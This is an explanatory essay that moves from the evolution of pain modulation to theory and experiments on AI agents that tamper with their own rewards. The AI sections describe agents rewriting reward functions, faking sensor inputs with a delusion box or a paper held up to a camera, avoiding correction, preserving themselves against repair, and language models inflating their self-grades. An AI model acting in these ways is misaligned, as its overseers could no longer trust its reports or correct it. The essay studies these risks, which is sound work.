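### A switch for a short-sighted planner

An extra option can't harm someone who always chooses well, because they can decline to use it. So if a pain switch takes few resources to build, it can reduce an animal's fitness only if the animal sometimes uses it badly.

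The earlier example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. An injured animal that suppressed its pain when an attack was fairly likely gained 0.04 units of fitness overall. Suppose the animal can now switch off its pain at will, but gives future injury only 30% of the weight it should. Sometimes it could gain 0.01 by silencing its pain, perhaps by reaching a little more food, but lose 0.02 through further injury. The animal treats that loss as only 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006, which is less than the 0.01 gain, so it silences the pain and ends up 0.01 worse off. After twenty such choices it has lost 0.20, five times the 0.04 it gained by suppressing pain when an attack was likely.

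| Design | One predator | Twenty small temptations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain always on | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Automatic gate that responds to signs of a predator | +0.04 | 0 | +0.04 |
| Switch, future injury counted in full | +0.04 | 0 | +0.04 |
| Switch, future injury counted at 30% | +0.04 | −0.20 | −0.16 |

More generally, if the animal counts only a fraction w of an injury's harm c, it misuses the switch whenever the gain lies between wc and c, which here means between 0.006 and 0.02. Four mistakes like those in the table are enough to cancel the benefit of escaping one predator.

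Pain can correct the animal's judgement by supplying the part of the harm it leaves out, (1 − w)c. If the injury hurts enough to add 0.014 to the 0.006 the animal already counts, the total equals the true harm, 0.02, and the animal leaves the food alone. An animal that can switch off the pain loses this correction in the situations where it needs it.

This is a small case of what Singh and colleagues call the optimal reward problem. They defined the best reward function relative to a particular agent and how it learns, so it depends on that agent's limitations. Sorg, Singh and Lewis write in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* that a designer can benefit from giving a limited agent goals that differ from the designer's own. For animals, evolution takes the designer's place.

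In Singh and colleagues' simulated world, where thirst kept an agent from eating, the best reward function gave a hungry agent −0.01 if it was not thirsty and −0.05 if it was. A perfect planner with full knowledge of its world would have needed no penalty for thirst, because it could have worked out that drinking leads to eating. The limited learner did better when the reward function penalized thirst from the start. The location of the water changed from one environment to the next, so each agent had to learn it. Pain may be built in for a similar reason, since damage to the body is bad almost everywhere, while each animal has to learn which bushes have thorns.

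Singh and colleagues' agents could not alter their rewards. If they had been able to cancel the thirst penalty with an effortless action, they would presumably have done so and then drunk too little. Better foresight would not have helped, because the agents were maximising reward, not fitness. A pain switch is therefore risky for an animal that cares about its future but underestimates injury, and also for one that plans perfectly but only wants to feel better.

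### Pain as a check on planning

Gwern makes a more general argument about systems that learn at two levels. A company can use forecasts, targets and internal measures to make thousands of decisions a day. These methods are fast, but they can all be wrong in the same direction. Bankruptcy is a very slow form of feedback, since it gives one result for years of decisions, but no internal report can change that result. Evolution likewise works slowly, through survival and reproduction, and it has produced brains that plan quickly and sometimes badly.

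Pain arrives within seconds, while natural selection acts over generations. Gwern claims that the unpleasantness of pain plays a similar part within a lifetime, by making harm to the body count against any plan that causes it. He imagines a mind that enjoys running across burning sand because it expects water on the other side. If there is no water, nothing makes that mind reconsider before it is crippled. A person who feels ordinary pain can still decide to cross the sand, but the burning counts against the plan the whole way.

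People with pain asymbolia, which can follow brain damage, notice a painful stimulus but are not bothered by it. Gwern reports that some injure or even kill themselves, which is some evidence that the unpleasantness of pain is important. The brain damage could also affect their judgement in other ways, so this evidence is no more conclusive than that from the genetic cases.

The researcher Steven Byrnes has proposed a division of the brain that shows where such a check might be. In his account, a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and the striatum, starts with little knowledge and acquires skills and beliefs during life. A largely innate steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies the signals that train it. *Reward Function Design* explains that learning systems of this general kind normally evaluate far-sighted plans using learned values rather than the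 reward itself. A person can therefore be convinced that a plan is good until the reward, or the pain, arrives and corrects those values.

If the learning subsystem could set pain directly, a mistaken belief could remove the signal that would have corrected it. The periaqueductal gray and the rostral ventromedial medulla, which control the gate, are both in the brainstem, as we would expect from Byrnes's division. But the separation is incomplete, because the cortex sends fibres to both and expectations can relieve pain. Signals from the cortex may influence the gate without determining its setting, because the brainstem weighs them against signals from the body.

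A weakness of Gwern's argument is that pain is also an imperfect measure of damage. It gives many false alarms, and fear or hunger can suppress it. Pain still protects the animal because its errors are largely independent of errors in the animal's plan. Even a pain signal that is often wrong can reveal a bad plan, as long as believing in the plan doesn't suppress the signal.

In *A possible evolutionary function of phenomenal conscious experience of pain*, Kolodny, Moyal and Edelman object that none of this requires pain to hurt. A self-driving car can avoid danger because its reward function penalises danger, without feeling anything. They suggest that several processes in the brain compete to control behaviour, and that pain is a penalty that keeps them from exaggerating their need for control. They compare this to chicks begging in a nest. Begging uses energy, so a chick gains by begging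 loudly only if it needs the food. This hypothesis has little direct evidence, but it also implies that pain should be hard to switch off, because a process that could cancel the penalty would be free to exaggerate.

### Pain that adapts to what can be learned

Seymour and his collaborators think of pain more as a control signal than as a fixed check, with the brain adjusting it to have the most useful effect on behaviour. Desch, Schweinhardt and colleagues summarise the idea in *Evidence for dopaminergic involvement in endogenous modulation of pain relief* (2023): pain should increase when an animal can learn from it or respond to it, and decrease when it would get in the way.

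Lasting pain makes an injured animal rest, but it also disrupts the concentration the animal may need to find a way of ending the pain. Zhang, Mano and colleagues (2018), in *The control of tonic pain by active relief learning*, tested whether the brain reduces lasting pain when there is something to learn about relief. They kept a painfully hot device, at about 44°C, on the left arms of 19 volunteers. The volunteers saw one of two pictures and pressed one of two buttons, which sometimes cooled the device by 13°C for four seconds. The better button brought relief 80% of the time for one picture and 60% for the other. In separate sessions, the volunteers got the same sequence of pictures and relief without any choice.

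Zhang and colleagues measured how much there was to learn by a quantity called associability, a running average of the size of recent prediction errors:

new associability = (1 − η) × old associability + η × |δ|

Here δ is the latest prediction error and η sets how quickly the average changes. If η is 0.5 and the associability is 0.2, a surprise of size 1 raises the associability to 0.6. A nearly expected outcome, with an error of 0.1, then lowers it to 0.35.

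While choosing, the volunteers rated the heat as slightly less painful when associability was high, but the average correlation was only −0.18 and barely significant (p = 0.048). Having a choice did not by itself reduce pain, as average ratings were almost the same without one. Zhang and colleagues ran a second experiment with 23 people, three pictures and chances of relief that drifted between 20% and 80%, so that there was always more to learn. Associability again predicted lower pain (p = 0.015), and was a better predictor than other measures of uncertainty. In both experiments it also correlated with activity in the pregenual anterior cingulate cortex, a region involved in placebo relief, though the scans cannot show whether that activity caused the drop in pain.

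Desch and colleagues found that choice did matter in a different task. Their 28 volunteers played a wheel of fortune in which winning reduced painful heat and losing increased it. They rated the heat as less intense after winning than after the same reduction without a choice, and as more intense after losing than after the same increase without a choice. Both effects were small. Perhaps choosing makes an outcome more informative, and so strengthens both relief and pain without changing background pain.

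These results conflict with a strict reading of Gwern's argument. If pain exists to correct mistaken beliefs, a time of great uncertainty seems the worst time to reduce it. The conflict is smaller if lasting pain and new pain have different roles. Zhang and colleagues' volunteers already knew that their arms hurt and needed to learn which button brought relief. They could still feel the device cool down, so weaker background pain did not prevent them from telling which button worked. Zhang and colleagues also cite evidence that uncertainty increases brief pains, the kind that teach an animal something new.

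People also can't use relief learning to switch off pain at will. Associability depends on how surprising recent events were, so a person can't raise it just by wanting less pain. They could seek relief through a task with unpredictable results, but associability can stay high whether those results are learnable or random. A machine that gave random results could therefore keep it high without the person ever learning how to end the pain.

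### Parasites that interfere with pain

Other organisms can also exploit a gate. *Neuroimmune Pain and Its Manipulation by Pathogens* (Lozo, Aktipis and Alcock, 2025) reviews cases in which a parasite or microbe seems to benefit from changing its host's pain. Nociceptive neurons warn the brain and help to start immune responses, so a pathogen that blocks them can weaken both defences.

The bacterium that causes leprosy invades the cells that support peripheral nerves and makes the nerve fibres degenerate, which helps the bacterium survive. This nerve damage partly caused the injuries Brand treated. *Toxoplasma gondii*, a parasite of rodents and other animals, activates opioid receptors in the gut and reduces nociception there, an effect that naloxone reverses. Several parasitic worms contain or produce substances like morphine. The saliva of one mosquito species that spreads dengue blocks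 a receptor on nociceptive neurons.

Some organisms benefit from increasing their hosts' pain. *Streptococcus pyogenes*, which can cause flesh-eating infections, makes nociceptive neurons release a molecule that suppresses part of the immune response. Lozo and colleagues speculate that the guinea worm also benefits. It causes a burning pain when it emerges through the skin, and people often relieve the pain by putting the leg in cold water, where the worm needs to release its larvae.

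They propose that hosts defend themselves by changing their sensitivity. Their formula for the best threshold is

threshold = (harmless contacts / contacts with pathogens) × (cost of unnecessary pain / cost of missing a pathogen)

In signal detection theory, the threshold for causing pain is how many times likelier the evidence must be if a pathogen is present than if it is not. Suppose harmless contacts outnumber pathogens by 99 to 1, and missing a pathogen does 33 times as much harm as unnecessary pain. The threshold is then 99/33 = 3. If pathogens make up one contact in ten, it falls to 9/33, or about 0.27, and much weaker evidence should cause pain. An adjustable threshold might also be harder for a parasite to defeat than a fixed one, although nobody has shown that adjustable sensitivity evolved for this reason.

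These examples show a weakness of any gate that chemicals can operate, including the automatic one. *Toxoplasma* can use opioid receptors only because its host has them. A deliberate switch would add another weakness, because other people could persuade someone to use it. They could get more work from an injured companion by persuading them to switch off all pain, and the companion would bear the damage. This is conjecture, but people can already influence each other's pain to a lesser degree through expectation, and a total switch would make that influence more dangerous.

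### A simulated body that learns its own gate

Balduzzi let a simulated body learn how to respond to injury. The body has an energy reserve, tissue at several locations and receptors that detect damage. Activity brings in energy but strains an injury, and repairing tissue uses energy. The receptors change how active each part of the body is, through a gain:

log(gain at a location) = a × (local receptor signal) + (b + c × hunger) × (total receptor signal)

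When a is negative, the body guards the injured part, and when b is negative, the whole body rests. When c is positive, a hungry body rests less. In this model, an injury hurts to the extent that the receptors reduce the body's responsiveness, so c also determines how much hunger suppresses pain.

Balduzzi first had the body learn a and b by improving its energy supply and the condition of its tissue, and it learned to guard the injury and rest. When a repair required more energy, the body rested more and the injury hurt more. He then varied how scarce energy was and let the body learn c as well. In all ten simulated systems c became positive, so hungry bodies rested less and felt less pain from their receptors, but they also lost more tissue. The total bad feeling hardly changed, because the injury now caused deeper hunger in place of some of the pain.

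In another version, the body, which Balduzzi calls a wirehead, learned to maximise its own responsiveness, including the part that came from the gain. It learned to become more active when injured. By the model's measure this felt good at first, but the energy reserve soon collapsed and the body lost the tissue.

In Balduzzi's simulation, a body with an adjustable gain learned to protect itself when its success was measured by something the gain could not inflate, but the same kind of body destroyed itself when turning up the gain counted as success. Natural selection resembles the first case, because whether a pain gate persists depends on the animal's survival and reproduction. An animal that adjusted the gate to feel better would be in the second case, since it would be measuring success by the gate's own output. The simulation can't show how hunger came to suppress pain in mice, because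 Balduzzi built the connection from hunger to the gain into the model, and the body learned only its strength and direction.

### When selection should grant control

These arguments suggest a rough condition for when a deliberate switch should evolve in addition to an automatic gate. Let m be the number of times an animal would rightly silence a pain that the gate would have left on, and G the average gain from doing so. Let n be the number of times it would silence a pain wrongly, L the average loss, and k the cost of building the switch and of others exploiting it. Selection should favour the switch when

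m × G > n × L + k

In the example with twenty small temptations, n × L is 0.20. If each good use gained 0.03 and k were zero, the animal would need at least seven good uses to have a net gain.

Better foresight reduces n, as long as the animal cares about its future body and not only about how it feels. L is smaller when injuries heal easily, or when the pain returns soon enough to make the animal stop. An automatic gate that reopens after an attack has this advantage, because the animal still learns that running on the leg did damage. If a switch stayed off, the animal would learn that running was harmless and take even less of the harm into account next time.

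Endurance reduces m, because a person can already run on a sprained ankle or hold still for an injection if the reason is good enough. They still feel the pain, so they do this only when they expect the benefit to outweigh it. A switch would mainly help where pain makes them limp or distracts them despite their determination, and the automatic gate already covers some of the most urgent of those cases.

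Partial control over pain may be beneficial even if full control would be harmful. Suppose that removing a fraction s of the pain brings a benefit of 0.02s but does 0.05s² of harm through further injury. The harm grows faster than the benefit because the first part of the pain is mostly false alarm, while the last part protects against serious damage. Removing all the pain gives a net loss of 0.03, while removing a fifth of it gives the largest possible net gain, 0.002. This could be why expectation relieves some pain but seldom all of it.

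A mutation that let animals switch off pain may also never have arisen for selection to act on. The connections from the cortex to the brainstem make this less likely but do not rule it out. Comparing species would be a better test. If the condition is right, animals that plan well and heal easily should have more control over their pain than others. No one seems to have made this comparison.

Painkillers now give people something close to a switch. Doctors can repair many of the mistakes people make with them, which keeps L low, but the pleasure of opioids can lead to addiction. Brand thought that most of his patients with rheumatoid arthritis would have ruined their hands within days or weeks if they could have disconnected their pain as Charles did. He had seen some take such large doses of steroids for relief that their bones lost calcium. The steroids themselves did that damage, but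 the patients' willingness to accept it shows how heavily a person in pain may discount future harm.

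## The theory of AI agents that can change their own reward

Brand's volunteer Charles could stop his artificial pain by disconnecting a wire. Similarly, an AI agent that receives its reward from a program on a nearby computer might be able to change that reward by editing the program. Whether it would do so depends on what it maximises, and since 2008 researchers have worked out the answer for several kinds of idealised agent.

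In a 2008 lecture transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro describes a chess-playing robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If the designer tells the robot to maximize this number, it can increase the number directly without playing chess. Omohundro compares this to the rats that pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains. A robot whose goal is to win actual games gains nothing by changing the register.

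The same reasoning applies to the goal itself. A utility function scores outcomes by how desirable they are. A robot that wants to win at chess would win fewer games if it replaced its utility function with a different one, so it has a reason to keep it. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the paper behind the lecture, Omohundro concluded that almost all advanced systems would protect their utility functions from modification and their measurements of utility from corruption. He allowed for some exceptions, such as an agent that adds a desire for retaliation to its utility function and shows this to its rivals to deter them from harming it.

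In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Bill Hibbard proved that an agent will not change its utility function if it judges every possible change by its current one and changes itself only when it expects a definite gain. But an agent can keep its utility function intact and still feed it false information.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box" that sits between the world and an agent's sensors. The agent can program the box to replace anything it would otherwise observe. They asked which of four agents with unlimited computing power would use the box after learning that it probably existed.

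The reinforcement learning agent receives its reward as part of what it observes, so it can program the box to show the maximum reward, 1, at every step. Let p be the agent's estimate of the probability that the box exists, and r the average reward it could get without using it. Using the box is then worth at least p per step. Doing without it is worth at most pr + (1 − p), even if we generously assume that the agent would always get the maximum reward in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

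p > 1 / (2 − r)

If honest work brings an average reward of 0.5, the agent will use the box once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists, and possibly sooner.

The goal-seeking agent succeeds when it observes a particular sequence of events, and each step of delay halves the value of success. If reaching the goal takes ten steps and the box can fake the sequence in four, faking it is worth 64 times as much. The agent will use the box even if it thinks there is only a 1 in 64 chance that it exists.

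The prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It programs the box to show something predictable and permanently stops observing the more complicated world outside.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids using the box constantly. It tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can, and it learns nothing about the world from images it programmed itself. Ring and Orseau suggested that such an agent might be the best basis for general artificial intelligence. But resisting delusion doesn't make it safe, because it would presumably value an informative experiment whether or not the experiment harmed anyone.

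Ring and Orseau also let the environment change the agents' code. A reinforcement learning agent that uses the box gets the maximum reward as long as its code stays the same, so under reasonable conditions it behaves like an agent whose only aim is to survive. It may have stopped doing its job, but it still has a reason to prevent people from repairing it.

### Function, inputs and people

An agent can tamper with its reward at several points, including the reward function itself. Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular sequences of moves. A capable agent could use the bug to set its own score.

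An agent can also change the reward function's inputs, as it does with a delusion box. In another example, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to have arrived, so it stops driving. The reward function still works correctly, but the location it receives is false.

When people's feedback trains the reward function, the agent can influence the people who give it. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings. If the assistant gets the user addicted to games, the user's preferences become easier to predict and satisfy, and the ratings go up, though the user may give each one sincerely.

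An agent can get reward for behavior its designer didn't want without tampering with anything. Ring and Orseau point out that a robot rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles will soon learn to drive in circles. Its reward function and sensors work as designed, but the designer chose the wrong thing to reward.

### Three agents that can rewrite themselves

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) studied agents that can change their own utility functions. At each step, the agent chooses both an action in the world and its utility function for the next step. In this model the agent can make any change at any time, which overstates what real systems can do.

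"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" (Everitt et al., 2016) compares three agents. The hedonistic agent scores each future moment by whatever utility function it will have at that moment. The ignorant agent uses its current function, but plans as if changing itself would have no effect on how it acts later. The realistic agent also uses its current function and correctly predicts how it would act after a change.

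Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface. Because of a bug, it can submit a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. The agent adds up utility over all future steps, multiplying the utility k steps ahead by γᵏ, where γ is between 0 and 1. A utility of 1 at every step therefore adds up to 1/(1 − γ).

To see how the agents differ, consider a made-up example in which γ is 0.9, good chess brings an average utility of 0.5 per step, and an agent that no longer cared about chess would get 0.1 by the original function.

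| Agent | Value of keeping the function | Value of rewriting it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Either |
| Realistic | 5 | 1 | Keeps |

The hedonistic agent gets the highest possible total reward by rewriting its reward function. The ignorant agent is indifferent to such changes, so it may rewrite the function or damage its circuits by accident, and then perform badly. The realistic agent predicts that its future self would have no reason to win if it rewrote the function, so it leaves the function alone.

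Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal plan, it will change itself only in ways that keep its future actions just as good by its original function. It could still make its code faster, for example. Hibbard had already shown that at least one optimal plan involves no self-modification. The later theorem is stronger because it covers every optimal plan, including those of an agent that breaks ties arbitrarily.

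They also admit that the realistic agent's good performance is "nearly tautological", since it is defined to maximise the original function. The hard part is building one. The theorem assumes that the agent already knows what every self-modification would do, but a real system would have to learn this, perhaps by making mistakes.

### Rocks and diamonds

In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter call the principle "current-RF optimization" (RF stands for reward function). A plainer name is current-function evaluation. Everitt and colleagues say Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to propose it, in 2007, for a program that could rewrite any part of itself.

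In one example, an agent on a small grid pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. It can step on special tiles to change whether each kind of object counts as +1 or −1. In a simple version with invented numbers, diamonds start at +1 and rocks at −1, as the designer intended. The agent has time either to bring in three diamonds or to change the rule for rocks and bring in eight rocks.

| Plan | Reward the agent would measure | Score by the current function |
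|---|---|---|
| Bring in 3 diamonds | 3 | 3 |
| Change the rule, then bring in 8 rocks | 8 | −8 |

An agent that maximises measured reward changes the rule, because doing so gives it a reward of 8 instead of 3. An agent that judges plans by its current reward function can also predict that it would measure a reward of 8, but it scores the eight rocks at −8 and pursues diamonds instead. If R(s, f) is the reward that function f assigns to state s, the first agent maximises the sum of R(sₜ, fₜ) over future times t. The second maximises the sum of R(sₜ, f_now), where f_now is its current function, so changing a later f can't raise a plan's score.

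### Wrong functions and deceived sensors

The same calculation leads an agent to protect a bad reward function. In Everitt and colleagues' own version of the grid, the function wrongly gives +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds until the agent passes a user who corrects it. With the numbers above, eight rocks are worth 8 and three diamonds −3 under the current function, so an agent that foresees the effect of the correction would avoid the user and collect rocks. In the 2016 paper, Everitt and colleagues had already warned that a realistic agent would resist correction, and that one designed to learn better values over time would have an incentive to stop itself from learning.

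Everitt and colleagues describe another version of current-function evaluation that avoids this. The agent plans as if its current function will govern all its future choices, even though the function may change. It expects no gain from avoiding the user or changing the rule itself, so it accepts the correction and collects diamonds. This agent closely resembles the ignorant agent of 2016, whose indifference made it prone to damaging itself. Designers may have to choose between an agent that guards its reward function against accidents and one that lets them change it. The second kind can also waste effort, for example by pushing rocks into the goal area and later pushing them out.

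A third option is for the agent to treat feedback as evidence about what the user wants, much as de Font-Reaulx thinks animals should treat reward. If this agent trusts the user, it visits the user as soon as possible to find out what to collect. But it may value information so much that it interrogates the user by force. The designers must also tell it how feedback relates to the user's wishes, and if they get this wrong, it may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

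Even the protection against rewriting assumes, among other things, that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can read the function, the agent may benefit from changing it to convince them that it will cooperate. This case resembles Omohundro's exception about retaliation.

Current-function evaluation also doesn't protect the agent's sensors. The chess agent might keep its utility function but alter the chessboard program so that it reports wins. Everitt and colleagues made a grid in which the agent sees only four nearby tiles and can cover them with fake diamonds, like pictures taped to a camera lens. If the reward function counts the diamonds in view, the agent can earn the most by putting up fake diamonds and standing in the goal area.

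Hibbard proposed applying the reward function to what the agent believes about the world. An agent that has taped a picture of a diamond to its lens has no reason to believe a diamond is in front of it. This solution works only if the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs. Suppose the agent represents 90% confidence that an object is a diamond as (0.9, 0.1), and after further training represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that still reads beliefs in the old format would encourage the opposite behaviour.

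### Decoupled approval

Kumar and colleagues built REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world, to study agents that can interfere with their feedback. The distance between two blocks can represent the reward, and the agent can push the blocks, so the reward channel is unprotected. Moving one block makes the reading wrong only until the system records the next reward, while moving the other makes every later reading wrong too.

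In Kumar and colleagues' model, an agent can also ask for feedback on an action it has not taken. Jonathan Uesato and colleagues used this idea in 2020 to develop decoupled approval. At each step, the agent chooses two actions separately, using the same policy (its rule for choosing actions). It carries out one and asks a supervisor how good the other would be. It learns only about the action it asked about.

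Suppose the supervisor gives honest work a score of 1 and tampering a score of −1, but tampering adds 10 to any score the supervisor gives at that step. An ordinary agent receives 1 when it works honestly and −1 + 10 = 9 when it tampers, so it learns to tamper.

Suppose a decoupled agent tampers half the time. When it asks for feedback on work, it receives a score of 11 if it is tampering and 1 if it is not, an average of 6. When it asks about tampering, it receives 9 if it is tampering and −1 if it is not, an average of 4. Tampering raises both averages by 5, so work still scores 2 points higher and the agent learns to work.

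Decoupled approval fails if tampering changes some answers more than others. For example, an agent that persuaded its supervisor that tampering was a good idea would raise the score only for tampering. The supervisor must also be able to judge an action without seeing its results, which is hard when the agent knows more than the supervisor. Decoupled approval also changes only what the agent learns to prefer, so an agent that already tampers can keep corrupting its feedback until it learns to stop.

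### Do trained agents seek reward?

Much of this theory is about agents that deliberately maximise reward or some function their designers gave them. Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reinforcement learning doesn't usually produce such agents. In his view, reward during training makes a system more likely to repeat what it just did when it meets similar situations. His example is a robot whose trainer presses a reward button each time it puts trash in a can. When the reward comes, the robot is presumably processing information about trash rather than the button, so it gets better at noticing trash and picking it up but doesn't learn to want the button pressed.

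Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also favours agents that head for red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for fitness but, as Tooby and Cosmides stressed, did not produce animals that pursue fitness itself.

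Turner also considers a robot that has learned what the button does. It can predict that pressing the button would make it more likely to press it again and that it would put away less trash as a result. If it cares about putting away trash, it won't press the button. Turner thinks people usually avoid wireheading because they too already care about other things. The robot reasons like the realistic agent, except that it judges the future by values it picked up in training, which may not be the ones its designers intended.

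The robot would therefore also have a reason to resist correction. In a note to the essay, Turner's collaborator Quintin Pope says such an AI would probably want to control the button anyway, to keep others from changing its values. The argument requires the robot to form those values before it tries the button. If it pressed the button by accident early in training, the reward would reinforce pressing it, so Turner recommends keeping the button out of reach until the robot can understand the consequences.

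In 2023 Turner added that his argument is limited to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly without teaching it to predict the world. He accepts that AIXI, the idealised reward maximiser on which Ring and Orseau based their agents, would take control of its reward, but doubts that real training produces anything like it. He had also not analysed language models, which may learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so training might strengthen thoughts about reward that they already have. Gwern disagrees with Turner and thinks a broad range of learning algorithms do produce agents that aim at reward, according to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on a web forum.

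*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) analyses an agent that learns what causes its rewards and plans accordingly. Turner's argument does not cover this kind of agent. In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen imagines a magic box that displays a number from 0 to 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The agent could suppose that its reward depends on the number on the box, or on the number that reaches the camera. Both hypotheses fit everything it has seen as long as nothing comes between the box and the camera.

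The agent can test whether the camera or the box determines its reward by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. Suppose it has 100 steps left and honest work earns 0.6 per step. If the camera determines the reward, using the paper gains the agent an extra 0.4 per step, or 40 in all. If the box does, a one-step test loses at most 0.6. Even if the agent gives the camera hypothesis only a 5% chance, the test has an expected gain of at least 0.05 × 40 − 0.95 × 0.6 = 1.43. When the agent tries the paper, it receives a 1, which supports the camera hypothesis and gives it a reason to keep the paper there.

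Cohen's agent works out the possibility by itself, without needing to have been rewarded for thinking about the camera. The disagreement with Turner is therefore largely about whether future systems will choose actions by predicting reward. Cohen's argument also reveals a problem for current-function evaluation. An agent that has to learn its reward function from the rewards it receives may currently have, as its best guess, that a 1 in front of the camera is what counts. If it judges the future by that guess, it will cover the camera.

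Cohen and colleagues discuss several ways to avoid this. An agent that maximizes only the next hour's reward has little time to seize control of anything, although Cohen warns that the agent might break the clock that ends the hour. A pessimistic agent judges each plan by the worst outcome it considers plausible, which should make it less likely to try anything as new as covering the camera. When all its options look bad, it asks a human mentor to act instead.

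Another proposal, quantilization, is to imitate a person but choose only among, say, the best tenth of the things that person might do, as measured by reward. Cohen thinks a much stricter cut-off could produce very useful behaviour and still be fairly safe if the imitation were exact. But a realistic model of a person will give a small probability to actions that can't be ruled out. If it gives a one-in-a-million chance to a plan that no person would carry out, an agent that picks from the best trillionth of possible actions can choose that plan, and is in effect maximising reward.

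## AI systems with access to their rewards, evaluators or memory

Most AI systems receive a reward only during training. A program or a person scores what the system does, and the training process uses the score to adjust the system's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. In deployment, when people use the finished system, the weights usually stay fixed and the system receives no reward that it could tamper with. It may still be able to change the tests used to judge its work, its own internal states, or notes that it will read later.

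If a system inflates its reward during training, the inflated reward reinforces that behaviour. A deployed system that disables a test receives no reinforcement for doing so, so the behaviour must come from its earlier training, instructions or notes.

### Models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, studied language models that set their own reward by grading their own answers. They first worked out when tampering is an agent's best policy. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1, that tampering always brings a reward of 1 and is always possible, and that honest work brings at most r on average, where r is less than 1. An agent that always tampers collects 1/(1 − γ) in total, where γ again sets how much later steps count. An agent that works honestly for one step and then does as well as it can collects at most r + γ/(1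 − γ). Honest work therefore loses at least

1/(1 − γ) − [r + γ/(1 − γ)] = 1 − r

A model that sets its own reward meets the proof's conditions because it can always give itself a 1. If honest work earns at most 0.8, each step of it gives up at least 0.2, whatever weight the agent places on future rewards. But the proof concerns the best policy, which a real model may not learn. That policy also doesn't require bad answers, since a correct answer graded 1 earns as much as nonsense graded 1.

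Africa and Ting trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on each of three tasks: deciding whether a film review was positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. In the first condition, an external score set the reward and the model did not grade itself. In the second, the model also graded itself, but its grade did not affect the reward. In the third, the model's own grade was the reward.

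When Llama's own grades set its reward for summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05. When the external score set the reward, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting measured grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. Inflation was about 0.92 for summaries and 0.20 for film reviews when grades set the reward, and the models inflated their arithmetic grades too. It fell to about 0.55 for summaries and to around zero or below for the other tasks when grades no longer set the reward.

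The link to reward therefore accounts for about 0.37 of the inflation on summaries. Some of the remaining 0.55 may come from the external score, which measures how closely a summary's wording matches a reference summary. A good summary in different words can score badly, so a reasonable grade may look inflated.

Africa and Ting suggest that models inflate their grades more on ambiguous tasks. A simpler explanation may be that the models were less accurate on those tasks, which left more room for inflation. Inflation can't exceed 1 minus accuracy, so a model that classifies 80% of reviews correctly can inflate its grades by at most 0.20, while one with 5% accuracy can inflate them by up to 0.95.

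Llama mostly stopped doing the tasks properly when it set its own reward, but Mistral still got 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades. The training method was model-free, the kind Turner's argument covers, so whenever a model happened to give itself a high grade, training made high grades more likely. This did not require either model to want reward or understand where it came from. Africa and Ting warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades even when they do not affect its reward, for example to influence whether people deploy it.

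The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that rewrites its own code. In 2025 its developers reported that one version had interfered with a check on its own output. The same year, Anthropic reported that a model which had learned to exploit flaws in its training rewards also began to misbehave in other ways.

### Reading internal states

A language model represents concepts as patterns in its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Researchers can steer a model by adding one of these patterns, and then test whether the model detects it.

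Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, told several of Anthropic's Claude models that someone might inject "thoughts" into them, then injected patterns for 50 randomly chosen words. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and then identified the word correctly. The report had to come first because a model that had already mentioned the word could have worked out the answer by reading its own output.

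Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when Lindsey used the most effective injection strength and place in the network. In 100 trials without an injection, none of Anthropic's publicly released models gave a false alarm. Injections also did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions. But the model often missed weak injections, and strong ones could make it produce nonsense or talk about the concept without recognising anything unusual. Even when it named the right concept, it may have invented the rest of its description.

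Lindsey also asked models to copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The word's pattern in their activations was stronger than when he told them not to think about it. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had a similar effect. Models can therefore change some of their internal states on request, but this experiment did not give them access to a training reward.

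Whether a model reports an injected concept depends on the concept and on the prompt. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports detection rates of at least 32% for 242 of 500 concepts and lower rates for the rest. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek et al., 2026) found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters normally denied that a concept had been injected, even though its activations contained clear signs of detection. When the researchers first gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms increased by only 0.6%. The model still could not reliably identify which of nine concepts had been injected. Its answers carried about 1.05 bits of information about the concept, whereas perfect identification would carry about 3.2 bits if all nine were equally likely.

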